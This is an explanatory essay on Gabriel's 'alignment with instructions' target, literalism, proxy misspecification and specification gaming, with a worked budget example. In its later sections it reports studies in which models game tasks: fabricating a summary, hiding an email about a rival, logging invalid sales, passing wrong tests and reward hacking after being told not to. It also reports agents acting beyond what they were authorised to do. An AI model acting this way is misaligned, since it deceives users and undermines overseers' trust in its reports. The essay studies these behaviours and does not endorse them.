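# Aligning AI with Literal Instructions: Gabriel's Simplest Target, Its Failures and the Replies

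## What Gabriel means by aligning AI with instructions

AI alignment is the branch of AI research that tries to make AI systems act as people want, or as the systems ought to. An engineer first needs to decide what to align a system with. The target could be what the user says, what the user means, what would be good for the user, or what is morally right. The first is the simplest, because the system just does what somebody tells it to do.

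In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) listed aligning AI with instructions first among six possible answers and argued that it is not enough. Iason Gabriel is a philosopher at the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, where he leads the Humanity, Ethics and Alignment Research Team, according to the programme of the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *Oxford Philosophy, Law, and Politics Colloquium*. Before joining DeepMind in 2017, he taught moral and political philosophy at Oxford and worked for the United Nations. According to The Next Web's *Meet the philosopher inside Google DeepMind*, which draws on a Guardian profile, people who thought about the risks of AI fell into two camps at the time. The "AI safety" camp worried about a future superintelligence going rogue, while the "AI ethics" camp worried about present harms such as biased facial recognition. Gabriel's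 paper tried to bridge them. In an interview about the paper, the Future of Life Institute's *Iason Gabriel on Foundational Philosophical Questions in AI Alignment* (2020), he said he wanted to show machine-learning researchers that questions about values deserved their attention, and philosophers that AI deserved theirs.

Gabriel divides the alignment problem into a technical part and a normative part. The technical part is how to encode values or principles in an AI system so that it reliably does what it ought to do. The normative part, which he writes about, is which values or principles to encode, if any. He doubts that the two separate cleanly, so engineers may not be able to build a system first and add its values later. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward, seems to him to suit moral theories that maximise something, such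 as utilitarianism, better than theories of rights, which rule out some acts whatever the gain.

Designing an AI to obey its user answers the normative question by letting the user's instructions decide. It can seem to avoid the question because the engineer leaves every choice of goals to the user.

### The six goals

Most of Gabriel's discussion of the goals concerns one person directing one AI system. He calls the person the principal and the system the agent. He uses "agent" to mean something that perceives its environment and chooses actions that make it more likely to achieve a goal. The principal is whoever directs the agent, and in other settings could be a company or a government.

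He wrote the list because people in the field were using different words as if they meant the same thing. The mathematician Norbert Wiener wrote in 1960 of the purpose "we really desire", the Asilomar AI Principles of "human values", and a group of DeepMind researchers in 2018 of the user's "intentions". Gabriel separates these and adds others:

1. Instructions: the agent does what the principal instructs it to do.
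2. Expressed intentions: the agent does what the principal intends it to do.
3. Revealed preferences: the agent does what the principal's behaviour shows the principal to prefer.
4. Informed preferences: the agent does what the principal would want, given full information and sound reasoning.
5. Interests: the agent does what is objectively best for the principal.
6. Values: the agent does what it morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines it.

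Suppose a traveller in Berlin types "book me the cheapest flight to Lisbon on Friday". On most Fridays, all six goals would probably lead to the same ticket. But if the cheapest itinerary leaves at 23:50 on Friday, has two changes and arrives on Saturday night, an agent that follows the literal instruction still buys it, because it is the cheapest one that leaves on Friday. An agent that follows expressed intentions works out that the traveller means to be in Lisbon on Friday, and pays forty euros more for the cheapest flight that arrives that day.

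An agent aligned with revealed preferences considers the traveller's booking history as well as the message. If the traveller has asked for "cheapest" ten times and switched to the afternoon flight every time, the agent books the afternoon flight. Now suppose that airport staff have called a strike for Friday afternoon and the traveller has not heard. An agent aligned with informed preferences books the morning flight, because the traveller would choose it if they knew about the strike. An agent aligned with the traveller's interests might not book a flight at all, for example if the traveller had an ear operation on Monday and wants to go despite knowing that flying so soon is a bad idea. An agent aligned with values also considers other people. If the traveller is going to Lisbon to confront a former partner who has a court order against any contact, the agent ought to give the effect on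 the former partner far more weight than the fare.

Each target further down the list gives less weight to the traveller's own words and more to somebody else's judgement. Gabriel still has reasons for moving down it. Behaviour is poor evidence of what people want, since many different sets of preferences would explain the same choices. People also sometimes prefer things that hurt them, or learn to want less because they have had little. Better information does not solve this, because, as Hume held, a fully informed and consistent person can still want something terrible. Aligning AI with people's interests deals with self-harm, but it may be in someone's interest to steal, which they are still not entitled to do. Aligning AI with values can take all of this into account, but people will disagree about whose values to use.

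### What the instructions passage contains

Gabriel's full definition of the first goal is "the agent does what I instruct it to do", which doesn't include the word "literal". On its own, this definition fits the agent that gets the traveller to Lisbon on Friday about as well as it fits the agent that buys the Saturday-night arrival. Someone who asked a human travel agent for the cheapest flight on Friday and received the Saturday-night ticket could fairly complain that they hadn't asked for it.

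The literal reading comes from the sentences around the definition. Just before the list, Gabriel reports a fairly clear consensus among technical researchers that agents should not follow instructions "in an extremely literal way". Just after the definition, he identifies "the tendency towards excessive literalism" as the difficulty with instructions. In the Future of Life Institute interview, he described the system he had in mind as one that does what people ask "without an understanding of context, side constraints and nuance".

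Gabriel's 2020 objection to literal agents applies to machines that read instructions literally because they have a weak grasp of language. The goal of following instructions does not itself require a literal reading. This matters for later proposals for instruction-following AI, which usually call for a system that acts on what the instruction means. That is the second goal on Gabriel's list, so his objection may not apply to them.

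Gabriel's passage on instructions raises two different problems without distinguishing them. The first is literalism, where the instruction leaves out background that a better listener could supply. He illustrates it with King Midas and his golden touch. The second is misspecification, where the stated objective leaves out part of what its author wants. His example is an agent that played the boat-racing game CoastRunners for points and never finished the race. When an objective is misspecified, the author may never have put the missing part into any form the agent could use, and Gabriel expects that an agent given a broad objective will probably end up optimising a stand-in that does not quite match the goal.

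A third problem, error by the principal, also applies to instructions, since an agent that does as it is told will carry out mistaken orders along with sound ones. Gabriel raises this problem outside the passage on instructions. Earlier, among the questions that open the discussion of goals, he asks what the agent should do if the person directing it lacks important information, reasons badly, or tries to involve it in harming themselves or others. Under expressed intentions, he adds that a principal's intentions may be faulty even when clearly expressed. In *The Challenge of Value Alignment*, Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021) explicitly include instructions, writing that instructions, intentions and preferences "can all be misinformed, irrational, or unethical".

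Of the three problems, researchers have worked most directly on what Gabriel calls the "instruction-intention gap", the difference between an instruction's literal meaning and what its author meant. He thinks they are right to work on it, but he also thinks it is hard. To really grasp the intention, a system may need a complete model of human language and interaction, including the institutions and practices that give words their implied meaning.

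Gabriel thinks closing the gap would not be enough. Some instructions refer to values directly ("do what is best for everyone"), and knowing the speaker's intentions will not settle what those words require. Intentions are also incomplete. Gabriel borrows the philosopher Michael Bratman's idea that an intention is part of a larger plan whose details people fill in as they go. An agent working at superhuman speed would reach the undecided details before anyone could direct it. An AI that understood intentions perfectly would also still book the flight for the traveller with the court order.

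Gabriel notes in a footnote that how much the point about speed matters depends on what sort of AI one expects. One possibility is a tool that understands and carries out instructions from a principal who always gives it coherent and continuous direction. The other is an agent that is unlikely to get such direction and so needs a stronger capacity to make moral decisions of its own. Instructions are a far more plausible target for the first kind of AI than for the second.

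### Direction inside constraints

Gabriel still gives instructions a role. He concludes that AI should not align with instructions, expressed intentions or revealed preferences "alone", and most of the argument depends on that last word. He distinguishes a minimalist aim, tying AI to some plausible scheme of human values and avoiding unsafe outcomes, from a maximalist one, aligning it with the best scheme. He suspects that the minimalist aim will ultimately be insufficient. A reader who wanted only safety could accept his objections and still settle for the minimalist aim.

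He proposes that AI should still follow a principal's directions, but within limits. He offers two models. The first is John Stuart Mill's Harm Principle, which holds that people should be free to act as they wish unless they would harm somebody else. The second is the Three Laws of Robotics from Isaac Asimov's science fiction. As Gabriel and Ghazavi set them out, a robot must not injure humans; it must obey humans, except where that would break the first law; and it must protect its own existence, unless that would break either of the first two.

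The two models Gabriel cites lead to different results for the traveller with the bad ear. Mill's Harm Principle limits only harm to others, so the agent books the flight and the traveller bears the consequences. Asimov's first law protects every human, including the one giving the orders, so an agent that followed it might refuse. Gabriel wants aligned AI to take account of "unethical or imprudent behaviour", and the Harm Principle by itself covers only the unethical kind. Anyone who adopts the nested scheme therefore has to decide how far to protect principals from themselves.

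Fixed rules can also conflict, as Gabriel and Ghazavi note from Asimov's own stories, and the system then needs some other principle to choose between them. Whoever writes the rules also needs a way to choose them. In the 2020 paper, Gabriel proposes looking for principles that people with different moral outlooks could accept as fair. People might already share some, such as human rights; they might choose others if they did not know their own place in society; or they might vote and deliberate. He tentatively suggests that people choosing without knowing their own position would want to keep opportunities for human control, partly for safety and partly because they value their own freedom. So the constraints and the principal's right to direct the agent could have the same justification.

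### The list in 2021 and 2024

Later restatements change the first goal. Gabriel and Ghazavi cut the list to three answers prominent among AI researchers: instructions, intentions and preferences. They describe the instructions approach as trying to put as much safety information as possible into the orders themselves, and they identify it with what the computer scientist Stuart Russell calls the "standard model". On this account, if an agent takes orders too literally, the principal has to write more careful ones. The Berlin traveller would have to add "arriving the same day", then "no more than one change", and so on.

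They write, however, that alignment with instructions and intentions may be "an important stepping stone" towards what they call social value alignment, in which AI systems embody principles widely endorsed by the people those systems affect. This view is more favourable than the 2020 paper might suggest, though it treats obedience as a step towards another goal.

By 2024 the subject had become chatbots and the assistants that companies were building from them. Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024), in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, repeat all six goals under the heading "Alignment with what?". They say that the most straightforward option is perhaps for an assistant to follow the user's instructions as the user intends them. This combines the first two goals from 2020 and removes literalism from the definition. They then ask about errors by the principal: should the assistant obey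 an instruction that would harm the user or that rests on a factual mistake?

Their definition requires an assistant to act in line with the user's expectations as well as instructions. The assistant should avoid strategies that would surprise the user and check in before doing anything the user may not expect. An assistant built this way would ask the traveller about the Saturday-night arrival before paying for it.

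The biggest change is that Gabriel and colleagues describe a relationship between four parties, instead of one person and one agent: the assistant, the user, the developer and society. They again use Mill's principle, here as a rough limit on what users may do with the technology, and they want assistants that are "loyal but not too loyal". They call an assistant misaligned if it disproportionately favours the user at society's expense, for instance by letting the user dominate other people. They also count the reverse as misalignment, such as when an assistant unduly limits its user's freedom for a collective goal like national security.

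## Literalism: following the words and missing the aim

King Midas is the usual illustration of what goes wrong when an AI does exactly as it is told. In the computer scientist Stuart Russell's version, in *Human Compatible* (2019), Midas asks for everything he touches to turn to gold. His wish is granted, but his food, drink and family turn to gold too, and he dies miserable and starving. Russell uses the story to warn that people may give a machine a goal that does not match what they want, and that a capable machine will achieve it anyway. Gabriel uses the same story to illustrate literalism.

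The Midas story illustrates literalism on only one reading. If the god had asked Midas, before granting the wish, whether it should cover his dinner, Midas might have answered "of course not". In that case he had taken an exception for granted and the god ignored it, whereas a better listener would have granted a slightly different wish. But Midas might have answered "yes, everything", because he could think of nothing but gold. Then the god understood him perfectly, and Midas wanted the wrong thing.

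Ovid's version in the *Metamorphoses* somewhat favours the second reading. Bacchus grants the wish but regrets that Midas did not ask for something better, and Midas later admits he has done wrong and begs him to take the gift back. If Bacchus had misunderstood him, Midas would have complained instead. Both faults could be present, since Midas might have exempted his food if asked and still have been foolish to want a palace full of gold. In that case, a better interpretation of the wish would have let him eat but would not have corrected his desire for gold.

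### From words to an act

To carry out an instruction, an agent has to read the words, fill in the background the speaker takes for granted, and decide what to do. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, gives an example of how this can fail. A user says "clean up my desktop", and the assistant deletes all the files.

"Desktop" probably means the computer screen and not the furniture, and "clean up" means removing clutter, which an agent could do in dozens of ways. The context rules out most of them. People keep files on the desktop because they are still using them, deleted work can be hard to recover, and somebody who asks for a tidy screen expects to find their things afterwards. An agent that takes this into account might sort the files into folders. If an agent considers only the words, deleting everything is arguably its best choice,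 because it is quick and leaves the desktop as clean as possible.

Ignoring the context can also make an agent do too little. Someone who tells an office assistant "the printer is out of paper" wants the paper refilled. Taken literally, the sentence only states a fact, so the assistant has no instruction to follow.

### Why longer instructions do not close the gap

Writing the background into the instruction doesn't work as a remedy, even between people. "Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment" (2018), by the computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, explains that contracts always have gaps. The parties cannot foresee every circumstance, spelling out the ones they do foresee is expensive, and a court could not verify some of the things they care about. Contracts still work because the law and social norms supply the missing terms.

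Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield borrow an example from earlier work on AI safety, in which a robot earns reward for carrying boxes across a room and a vase stands in its path. If the reward counts only boxes, the robot has no reason to avoid the vase. A human worker whose contract mentions only boxes would walk around it, because anyone in that job knows that the employer would object to a broken vase and other people would agree. The worker's real contract therefore includes many unwritten terms. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that an AI system needs some way to work out which terms people would read into its orders. They write mainly about reward functions that engineers design, but a typed instruction has gaps for the same reasons.

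Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, made a related point in "The Hidden Complexity of Wishes" (2007). He imagines a machine that can bring about any outcome its user describes, by any available route. The user, whose mother is trapped in a burning building, wishes for her to be far away from it. The gas main explodes and throws her body clear. If the user had specified that she be alive, the machine could still have left her with terrible injuries. If the user had also ruled out injuries, it could have saved her in a way that harmed the firefighter next to her. Yudkowsky concludes that such a machine is safe only if it shares all of the user's standards for judging outcomes.

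His machine understands neither language nor people, so the example is evidence against relying on clauses, but it is weaker evidence about an agent that already has most of that background understanding. The danger also depends on the machine's power, because each new clause blocks one bad route, and a machine that can blow up gas mains has many more routes than one that can only move files around.

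### Knowing what people mean

Since Yudkowsky wrote in 2007, language models have learned from an enormous amount of human writing, which includes most of the background his machine lacked. A current chatbot could easily explain that the user wants their mother out of the building alive and unhurt. Matthew Barnett made a similar argument in "Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument" (2023). He wrote that GPT-4 could already judge outcomes roughly as people do, so putting human values into a form a machine can use looks easier than Yudkowsky and his colleagues had expected.

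The standard reply predates the models, and Rob Bensinger gave it in the title of a 2013 essay, "The genie knows, but doesn't care". A system can understand what somebody means without acting on it, because what it does depends on the goals that training gave it. Similarly, staff who "work to rule" during a labour dispute follow the rulebook to the letter because they know that this isn't what their manager wants.

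The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, agrees that language models are good at "do what I mean" and that this helps, but he doubts that it solves the problem in the end. He thinks a sufficiently capable system may take interpretation too far, following the spirit of its rules until its own logic leads it towards maximising the overall good, as happened to the robots in Asimov's stories.

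Barnett's point weakens Gabriel's 2020 objection, which was about machines with a poor grasp of context. Current models usually have the background knowledge they need for everyday requests. But a model's ability to explain an instruction is only weak evidence that it will use that knowledge when it chooses how to act.

### Checking before acting

Seth Herd, an alignment researcher, proposed a target that combines interpretation with a safeguard. In "Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI" (2024), he calls it "do what I mean and check". As a procedure, it goes roughly like this:

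1. The principal gives an instruction in ordinary language.
2. The AI infers what the principal most likely means.
3. If the request is a major one, the AI describes what it plans to do and what it expects to happen, and asks whether the principal wants that.
4. The principal approves the plan, changes it or drops it.
5. The AI carries out the version that the principal approved.

Checking with the user before acting would rescue a Midas who had assumed he could still eat, since he would learn in time that his food would turn to gold. It would also save the files on the desktop, because the user could answer "Shall I delete these 200 files?" in a few seconds.

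The procedure depends on the AI recognising which requests are major. An agent that doesn't know why people keep files on their desktops may also think deleting them is minor, and so never ask. The principal can only object to consequences that the AI describes. Asking about everything isn't a good solution either. OpenAI warns in its 2025 *Model Spec* that constant confirmations for trivial actions could "habituate the user to automatically confirming all requests".

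### OpenAI's letter-and-spirit rule

OpenAI's instructions for its own models include something close to Herd's target. The 2025 document has a section called "Respect the letter and spirit of instructions", which directs the assistant to consider the underlying intent and context as well as the literal wording. The rule has the highest level of authority in OpenAI's chain of command, so neither developers nor users can switch it off.

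OpenAI also limits how far the assistant may go in following the spirit of an instruction. It should never pursue goals "in ways that aren't directly stated or logically dictated by the instructions". If a user is having trouble with a colleague, the assistant can suggest how to approach them but must not message them itself. When the user's aim is unclear and the assistant can take actions, it should try to minimise irreversible harm from a misunderstanding. It should lean towards asking before any step that could do harm if the instruction doesn't fit what the user otherwise seems to want, or if the user may have made a slip, such as leaving out a "not".

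One of OpenAI's worked examples is close to the desktop case. A user asks the assistant to unsubscribe from newsletters they don't read and to delete old promotional emails. In the approved response, the assistant first offers a list of the newsletters, and it suggests archiving the emails so the user can recover them. The user quite possibly did mean "delete", but a mistaken deletion would be hard to undo, so the assistant proposes the safer option and leaves the decision to the user.

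The rule has survived several revisions. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* for 18 August 2026 describe changes on teenagers, false premises and the model's own limits, but mention none to this section. A larger revision followed on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, says that models taking more consequential actions need to "go beyond just interpreting the specific instructions they receive". The new version is organised around five values, the first of which is faithfulness to human intent. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports a new subsection on how earlier conversations, memories and other context, which a literal reader leaves out, should inform the model's understanding of what people want.

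Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and found that the new one has a similar philosophy but discusses letter and spirit at greater length. In a passage he quotes, OpenAI rejects both a model that "follows instructions only literally", and so fails in cases its users did not anticipate, and a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants", and so replaces their judgement with its own. OpenAI wants the model to point out what the user may have overlooked and let the user decide.

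Two of the changes relate to the desktop case. OpenAI replaced the list of risks that had included the example. It also moved the principle about controlling side effects, which covers deleting files, from the top level to one that users can override. Mowshowitz regrets the move, but he reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus judged that it makes no practical difference, given what users could already do.

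### Literalism on purpose

According to Anthropic's developer guide *Prompting Claude Opus 4.8*, the model interprets prompts "literally and explicitly", particularly at lower effort settings. It does not extend an instruction from one item to the next or infer requests that the user didn't make. A developer who wants the same formatting throughout a document should therefore specify that it applies to every section, "not just the first one". Anthropic lists precision and predictable behaviour as advantages of this literalism, which are useful for extracting data and for automated pipelines.

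The guide also shows how this can go wrong in code review. Developers often tell a model to report only serious problems. Opus 4.8 may investigate the code as thoroughly as earlier models did, find minor bugs, and then leave them out because they aren't serious enough. Its measured detection rate can then drop even though it has become better at finding bugs. Anthropic advises developers to ask for every issue and filter the list afterwards.

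This is different from the literalism Gabriel had in mind in 2020. Opus 4.8 found the minor bugs and left them out because the developer had told it to. In a pipeline, a programmer may even intend a literal reading. When a programmer asks for a date in a particular format because another program will read it, the shared background includes the expectation that the model will add no extra text.

Claude Sonnet 5 shares this trait with Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, the index to its guides, lists literal instruction following among the ways Sonnet 5 differs from Sonnet 4.6. The entries for Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Fable 5.2 do not mention it, but they mostly list differences from the previous model, so the omission is weak evidence that the trait has gone. The entry for Claude Fable 5 does list instruction following as a difference from Opus 4.8, so the Fable models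 may behave differently. For all its current models, Anthropic still recommends asking explicitly for anything beyond the strict task. It also supplies two prompts that let developers choose, to some extent, how literal a model will be. One makes the model act on its best guess about the user's intent, and the other makes it wait for a clear instruction.

Caution about unstated wishes also has a safety benefit. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that some of its agents had read routine instructions as permission to do things nobody had authorised.

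### Measuring the cost

*Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a literal reading loses. Its main example is an online shop whose checkout keeps timing out. The owner asks an AI agent to "Add a retry module to pay again". The shop's logs show that when a payment times out, it has usually gone through and only the confirmation was lost. An agent that builds what the owner asked for will charge customers twice.

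The researchers built 64 tasks of this kind, 40 in software engineering and 24 in research. Each has five requirements that a program can check, and the agent can discover all of them from the project's files, records or test runs. The opening instruction never covers more than two of the five. They ran each model under three conditions. In the literal condition, they told it to treat the owner's requests as the complete specification and to infer nothing further. In the partial condition, it received the same incomplete instruction but was free to treat it as evidence and investigate. In the full condition, the instruction spelled out every requirement. These are the results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol on its first attempt:

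| Condition | Requirements met | Tasks with all five met |
|---|---|---|
| Literal | 31.9% | 3.1% |
| Partial | 48.8% | 10.9% |
| Full | 88.8% | 64.1% |

Allowing agents to infer helped, but most of the loss remained. Across eight frontier models, the full-completion rate was 53 to 67 percentage points lower with the partial instruction than with the full one. Liu and colleagues also had three of the models write a plan first, but this did not raise the completion rate for any of them.

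The researchers prompted the models to behave literally, so the literal scores don't show how literal the models normally are. They also designed each task so that doing only what the owner asked would fail, and the owner was played by another language model, GPT-5.6-Terra. The team's review of 100 real sessions between users and coding agents is better evidence of how often users' instructions are incomplete in practice. In 56% of those sessions, the first instruction left out something that turned out to be necessary. About half of the useful requirements that users added later could have been inferred from information the agent already had.

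Liu and colleagues also examined 100 failed runs from the partial condition, and the results give some support to the distinction between knowing and acting. In 21 runs, the agent ran a test that showed the problem, then never fixed it. In another 25, it made up its own rule and defended it against the project's documented rule. The agents had the evidence, although some may not have understood it.

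Herd's checking step would not have helped the shop owner much. An agent in these tasks can ask questions, but the simulated owner answers only from what it knows, and otherwise replies "I do not know" and tells the agent to check the project. The owner sincerely intended a retry, and left out the duplicate charges because they did not know the first payment had gone through, not because the charges seemed too obvious to mention. An agent that reads the logs and charges each customer once is going beyond expressed intentions, the second of Gabriel's six goals, towards informed preferences, the fourth.

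In the payment case that step is easy to defend, because hardly any shopkeeper would want to charge customers twice. Other cases will be less clear, and then it matters whether the agent acts on its inference or reports it. The benchmark rewards an agent that simply builds the right thing. Under OpenAI's October 2026 rules, a model that suspects its user would choose differently with more information should provide that information and let the user choose.

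## Misspecification: optimising an incomplete statement of the goal

An agent that reads a shop's payment logs can find what the owner left out of a request. The boat-racing agent in Gabriel's second example had no such source of information, because its makers gave it only a score.

*Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes an agent that OpenAI trained with reinforcement learning to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Most people would try to win by finishing the course quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game doesn't directly reward progress around the course. Players score by hitting targets along the route, and OpenAI assumed that a high score would go with finishing the race. The agent instead found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over the same three targets, timing each pass to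 catch them as they reappeared. Although it kept catching fire, crashing into other boats and going the wrong way, it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

The score was a proxy objective, a measurable stand-in for the goal. Clark and Amodei note that designers use proxies because it is hard to write down exactly what they want, and that proxies often work well. Gabriel, citing a 2018 piece by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, makes the stronger claim that even if a proxy is "almost" right, the outcome that maximises it could be disastrous by the standard of the true objective.

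### A small worked case

Suppose a town has nine units of money to divide between roads (a), schools (b) and flood defences (c). The true value of a budget is ln a + ln b + ln c, so each extra unit spent on something adds less than the one before. Flood defences always get at least 0.01 units. The council asks an AI to plan the budget but, after years without a flood, forgets about the defences, so the AI maximises ln a + ln b.

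| Roads, schools, flood defences | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 5 (the current budget) | 1.39 | 3.00 |
| 3, 3, 3 | 2.20 | 3.30 |
| 4.495, 4.495, 0.01 | 3.01 | -1.60 |

At first the AI does some good, because the town was overspending on flood defences. A little more money there adds value at a rate of 1/5 per unit, compared with 1/2 for roads or schools. At (3, 3, 3) the three rates are equal and the true value is at its highest. After that, every transfer lowers the true value, but the proxy keeps rising because it leaves out flood defences. Once flood defences fall below about 1.38, the town is worse off than when it started.

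Two of the proxy's three terms are exactly right. If the council had checked on the AI halfway through, it would have seen the proxy and the town's welfare rise together, and might well have concluded that the proxy was good.

The outcome also depends on how far the AI can cut the neglected item. If the law required at least 2 units for flood defences, the AI would stop at (3.5, 3.5, 2), which is worth 3.20, still more than the original budget. With a minimum of 0.0001, the final value would be -6.20.

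### The general theorem

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove a general version in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each, but the attributes compete for limited resources. A robot maximises a proxy that leaves out at least one attribute.

Their first theorem is that if the robot's optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. If an omitted attribute were above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to increase something the proxy includes. This would raise the proxy, so the robot would not have settled yet.

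A minimum may be tolerable, as with the legal requirement of 2 units, so the second theorem gives the conditions for real harm. For any level of utility u, however low, fully optimising the proxy pushes the person's true utility down to u or below if an omitted attribute can fall far enough. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that this holds for every such proxy and every u exactly when the set {s : C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u} is compact, meaning closed and bounded, for every u. Here C is the resource constraint and U is the person's utility, so the set contains the states that are both feasible and worth at least u. Roughly, the condition means that pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad.

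The theorem applies whichever attributes the designer omits and whatever method the robot uses. But it relies on every attribute using up shared resources, which isn't always true. If floods would wreck the roads, an AI optimising only for roads and schools would still have a reason to pay for flood defences. The theorem also assumes that the robot optimises fully. A weaker robot might stop near (3, 3, 3) and leave the town better off. So the result is a warning about powerful optimisers with fixed goals, but it doesn't show that every imperfect goal does harm.

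### Rewards are not instructions

CoastRunners is an odd example to use against instructions, because OpenAI gave the agent no instructions, only a reward function, which is a rule that turns events in the game into points. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the evaluation organisation METR, points out that the agent had no general knowledge of what the objects in the game represented or how people meant it to be played. It could not have known that it was doing anything wrong. Gabriel's example works if an "instruction" is any objective that a designer gives a machine, but today's models make it necessary to distinguish instructions from objectives.

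Developers train language models partly on rewards, for instance for writing code that passes a set of tests. Users then instruct the trained models in words. Both the rewards and the instructions can be misspecified. The rewards might favour any method that gets a high score, so that the model later uses such a method even when the user has forbidden it. A user might also say "make all the tests pass" when one of the tests is wrong, and an obedient model will produce bad code.

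In the second case, the model isn't doing what its principal told it to do. This suggests that developers may aim for an obedient model and fail to get one, but it isn't an argument against obedience as a target.

Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, built eight settings to measure specification gaming, in which a model scores well in a way its users or developers don't want:

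| Setting | The model's task | What counts as gaming |
|---|---|---|
| Customer service | Help customers, then share a link for rating the model | Withholding the link more often from angry customers |
| Data entry | Summarise several articles, one of which is missing | Inventing a summary of the missing article |
| Email assistant | Decide which emails the user should read | Hiding an email that recommends a rival email assistant |
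| Sales | Record confirmed sales, which fall short of the quota | Logging an invalid sale to reach the quota |
| Coding (easy and hard versions) | Write a correct program that passes every test, although one test is wrong | Passing the wrong test |
| Multiple choice: known score | Answer a question after learning that the grader favours a wrong answer | Giving the wrong answer |
| Multiple choice: rewarded action | Choose between a good action and a bad one that earns more reward | Choosing the bad action |

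Every frontier model they tested gamed at least sometimes in most of the settings. xAI's Grok 4 did so most, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 did so least. In one data-entry run, Sonnet 3.7 found the empty file, read the script that would check its work, saw that it checked only the format, and made up a summary. These models date from 2025, so the ranking is weak evidence about current ones.

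Only some of this behaviour is disobedience. The customer-service prompt told the model to mention the link in its final message, so a model that left it out broke a clear instruction. But the coding prompt asked for a program that was correct and also passed every test, which was impossible because one test was wrong. A model that satisfied that test still followed part of its instructions.

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also compared four pairs of openly available models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. Gaming became more common in all four pairs, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. The average increase was 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others, possibly because so much of this training uses coding problems. Some of the rise may be due to greater skill, since the earlier models sometimes couldn't get far enough in the harder settings to game them.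 Letting models reason for longer had a weaker effect. All six models tested gamed more at high reasoning effort than at low, but the error bars overlapped for three of them.

### Gaming after an order not to

When Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues told the models not to use the specific exploit in each setting, gaming fell for every model except Sonnet 3.7, which already had a low rate. Gaming almost disappeared in the sales setting but fell much less in the coding ones. An ordinary user would probably reduce gaming less, because they wouldn't know which exploits to forbid.

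METR reported the most discouraging result in June 2025. It added different instructions to a programming task for OpenAI's o3 and ran each version 20 times. Telling o3 to solve the task the intended way, not to cheat, or not to reward hack (another name for specification gaming) had a "nearly negligible effect", and o3 still gamed the task in most runs. On a different task, METR asked o3 whether the plan it had just produced fitted the user's intention, and it answered "no" ten times out of ten. Gaming was much rarer on METR's broader set of tasks, where an earlier version of o3 did it in 0.7% of runs.

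More recent models respond better to a prohibition. Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models a set of cybersecurity challenges. With no rule against cheating, the models tried to cheat on 33.0% of the tasks. A simple prohibition reduced this to 18.6%, and a stricter one that listed the forbidden actions and threatened automatic failure reduced it to 8.5%. Only the last two figures measure disobedience, since the models were free to use all their tools in the first condition. Claude Opus 4.8's rate fell from 65.2% to 8.7% and then to zero. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, also found that forbidding hacks in puzzle games reduced them for all five models tested but did not end them.

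Some of the remaining gaming seems to happen because the model has an impossible instruction and no obvious alternative. Gomez (2026), in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, tested eight models on nine coding problems with faulty checkers. Adding a short prohibition to the prompt cut gaming from 23.6% to 16.9%. A written policy combined with a tool for reporting the fault cut it to 5.3%, and six of the eight models stopped entirely. The models solved about as many problems as before. Nine problems is a small sample, and the prompt also told the models that reporting was better than gaming, so the tool may not account for the whole reduction.

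Models from different developers also vary a lot in whether they report an impossible task. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated in 240 attempts at impossible coding tasks, and they reported the contradictory test in 238 of them. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 86% of its attempts, Qwen3.7-Plus in 69% and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 65%. When these three cheated, they clearly explained the conflict to the user only 27% of the time. Training on rewards therefore doesn't make gaming inevitable, at least on tasks like these.

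It is less clear whether the problem grows as models improve. *ImpossibleBench* (2025), which also used coding tasks that a model can pass only by cheating, found that stronger models generally cheated more. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found no clear trend in its cybersecurity tests. According to AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, every model it checked sometimes tried something out of scope or against the rules, and the differences between models probably come from how developers train them. When AISI asked the models about what they had done, the models called it wrong less than half the time. AISI thinks some may have misunderstood what was allowed.

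### Replacing a faulty order

Supporters of instruction-following have a good reply to the boat and budget examples, which is that an order doesn't have to be complete at the start if the principal can replace it later. The council could notice that flood defences had fallen to 3 and tell the AI to protect them. Herd counts this among the approach's main strengths because developers then have less need to get everything right on the first attempt. His checking step might also reveal the omission before any money moved.

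Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that correction can work in their model. At regular intervals, the person gives the robot a new proxy made up of the attributes that currently matter most. The person's utility rises as long as those attributes differ enough in importance from the rest. For this to work, the robot must not waste resources, change the world too quickly between corrections, or interfere with the person's ability to correct it. If it might waste resources, the only safe choice in the worst case is to switch it off immediately.

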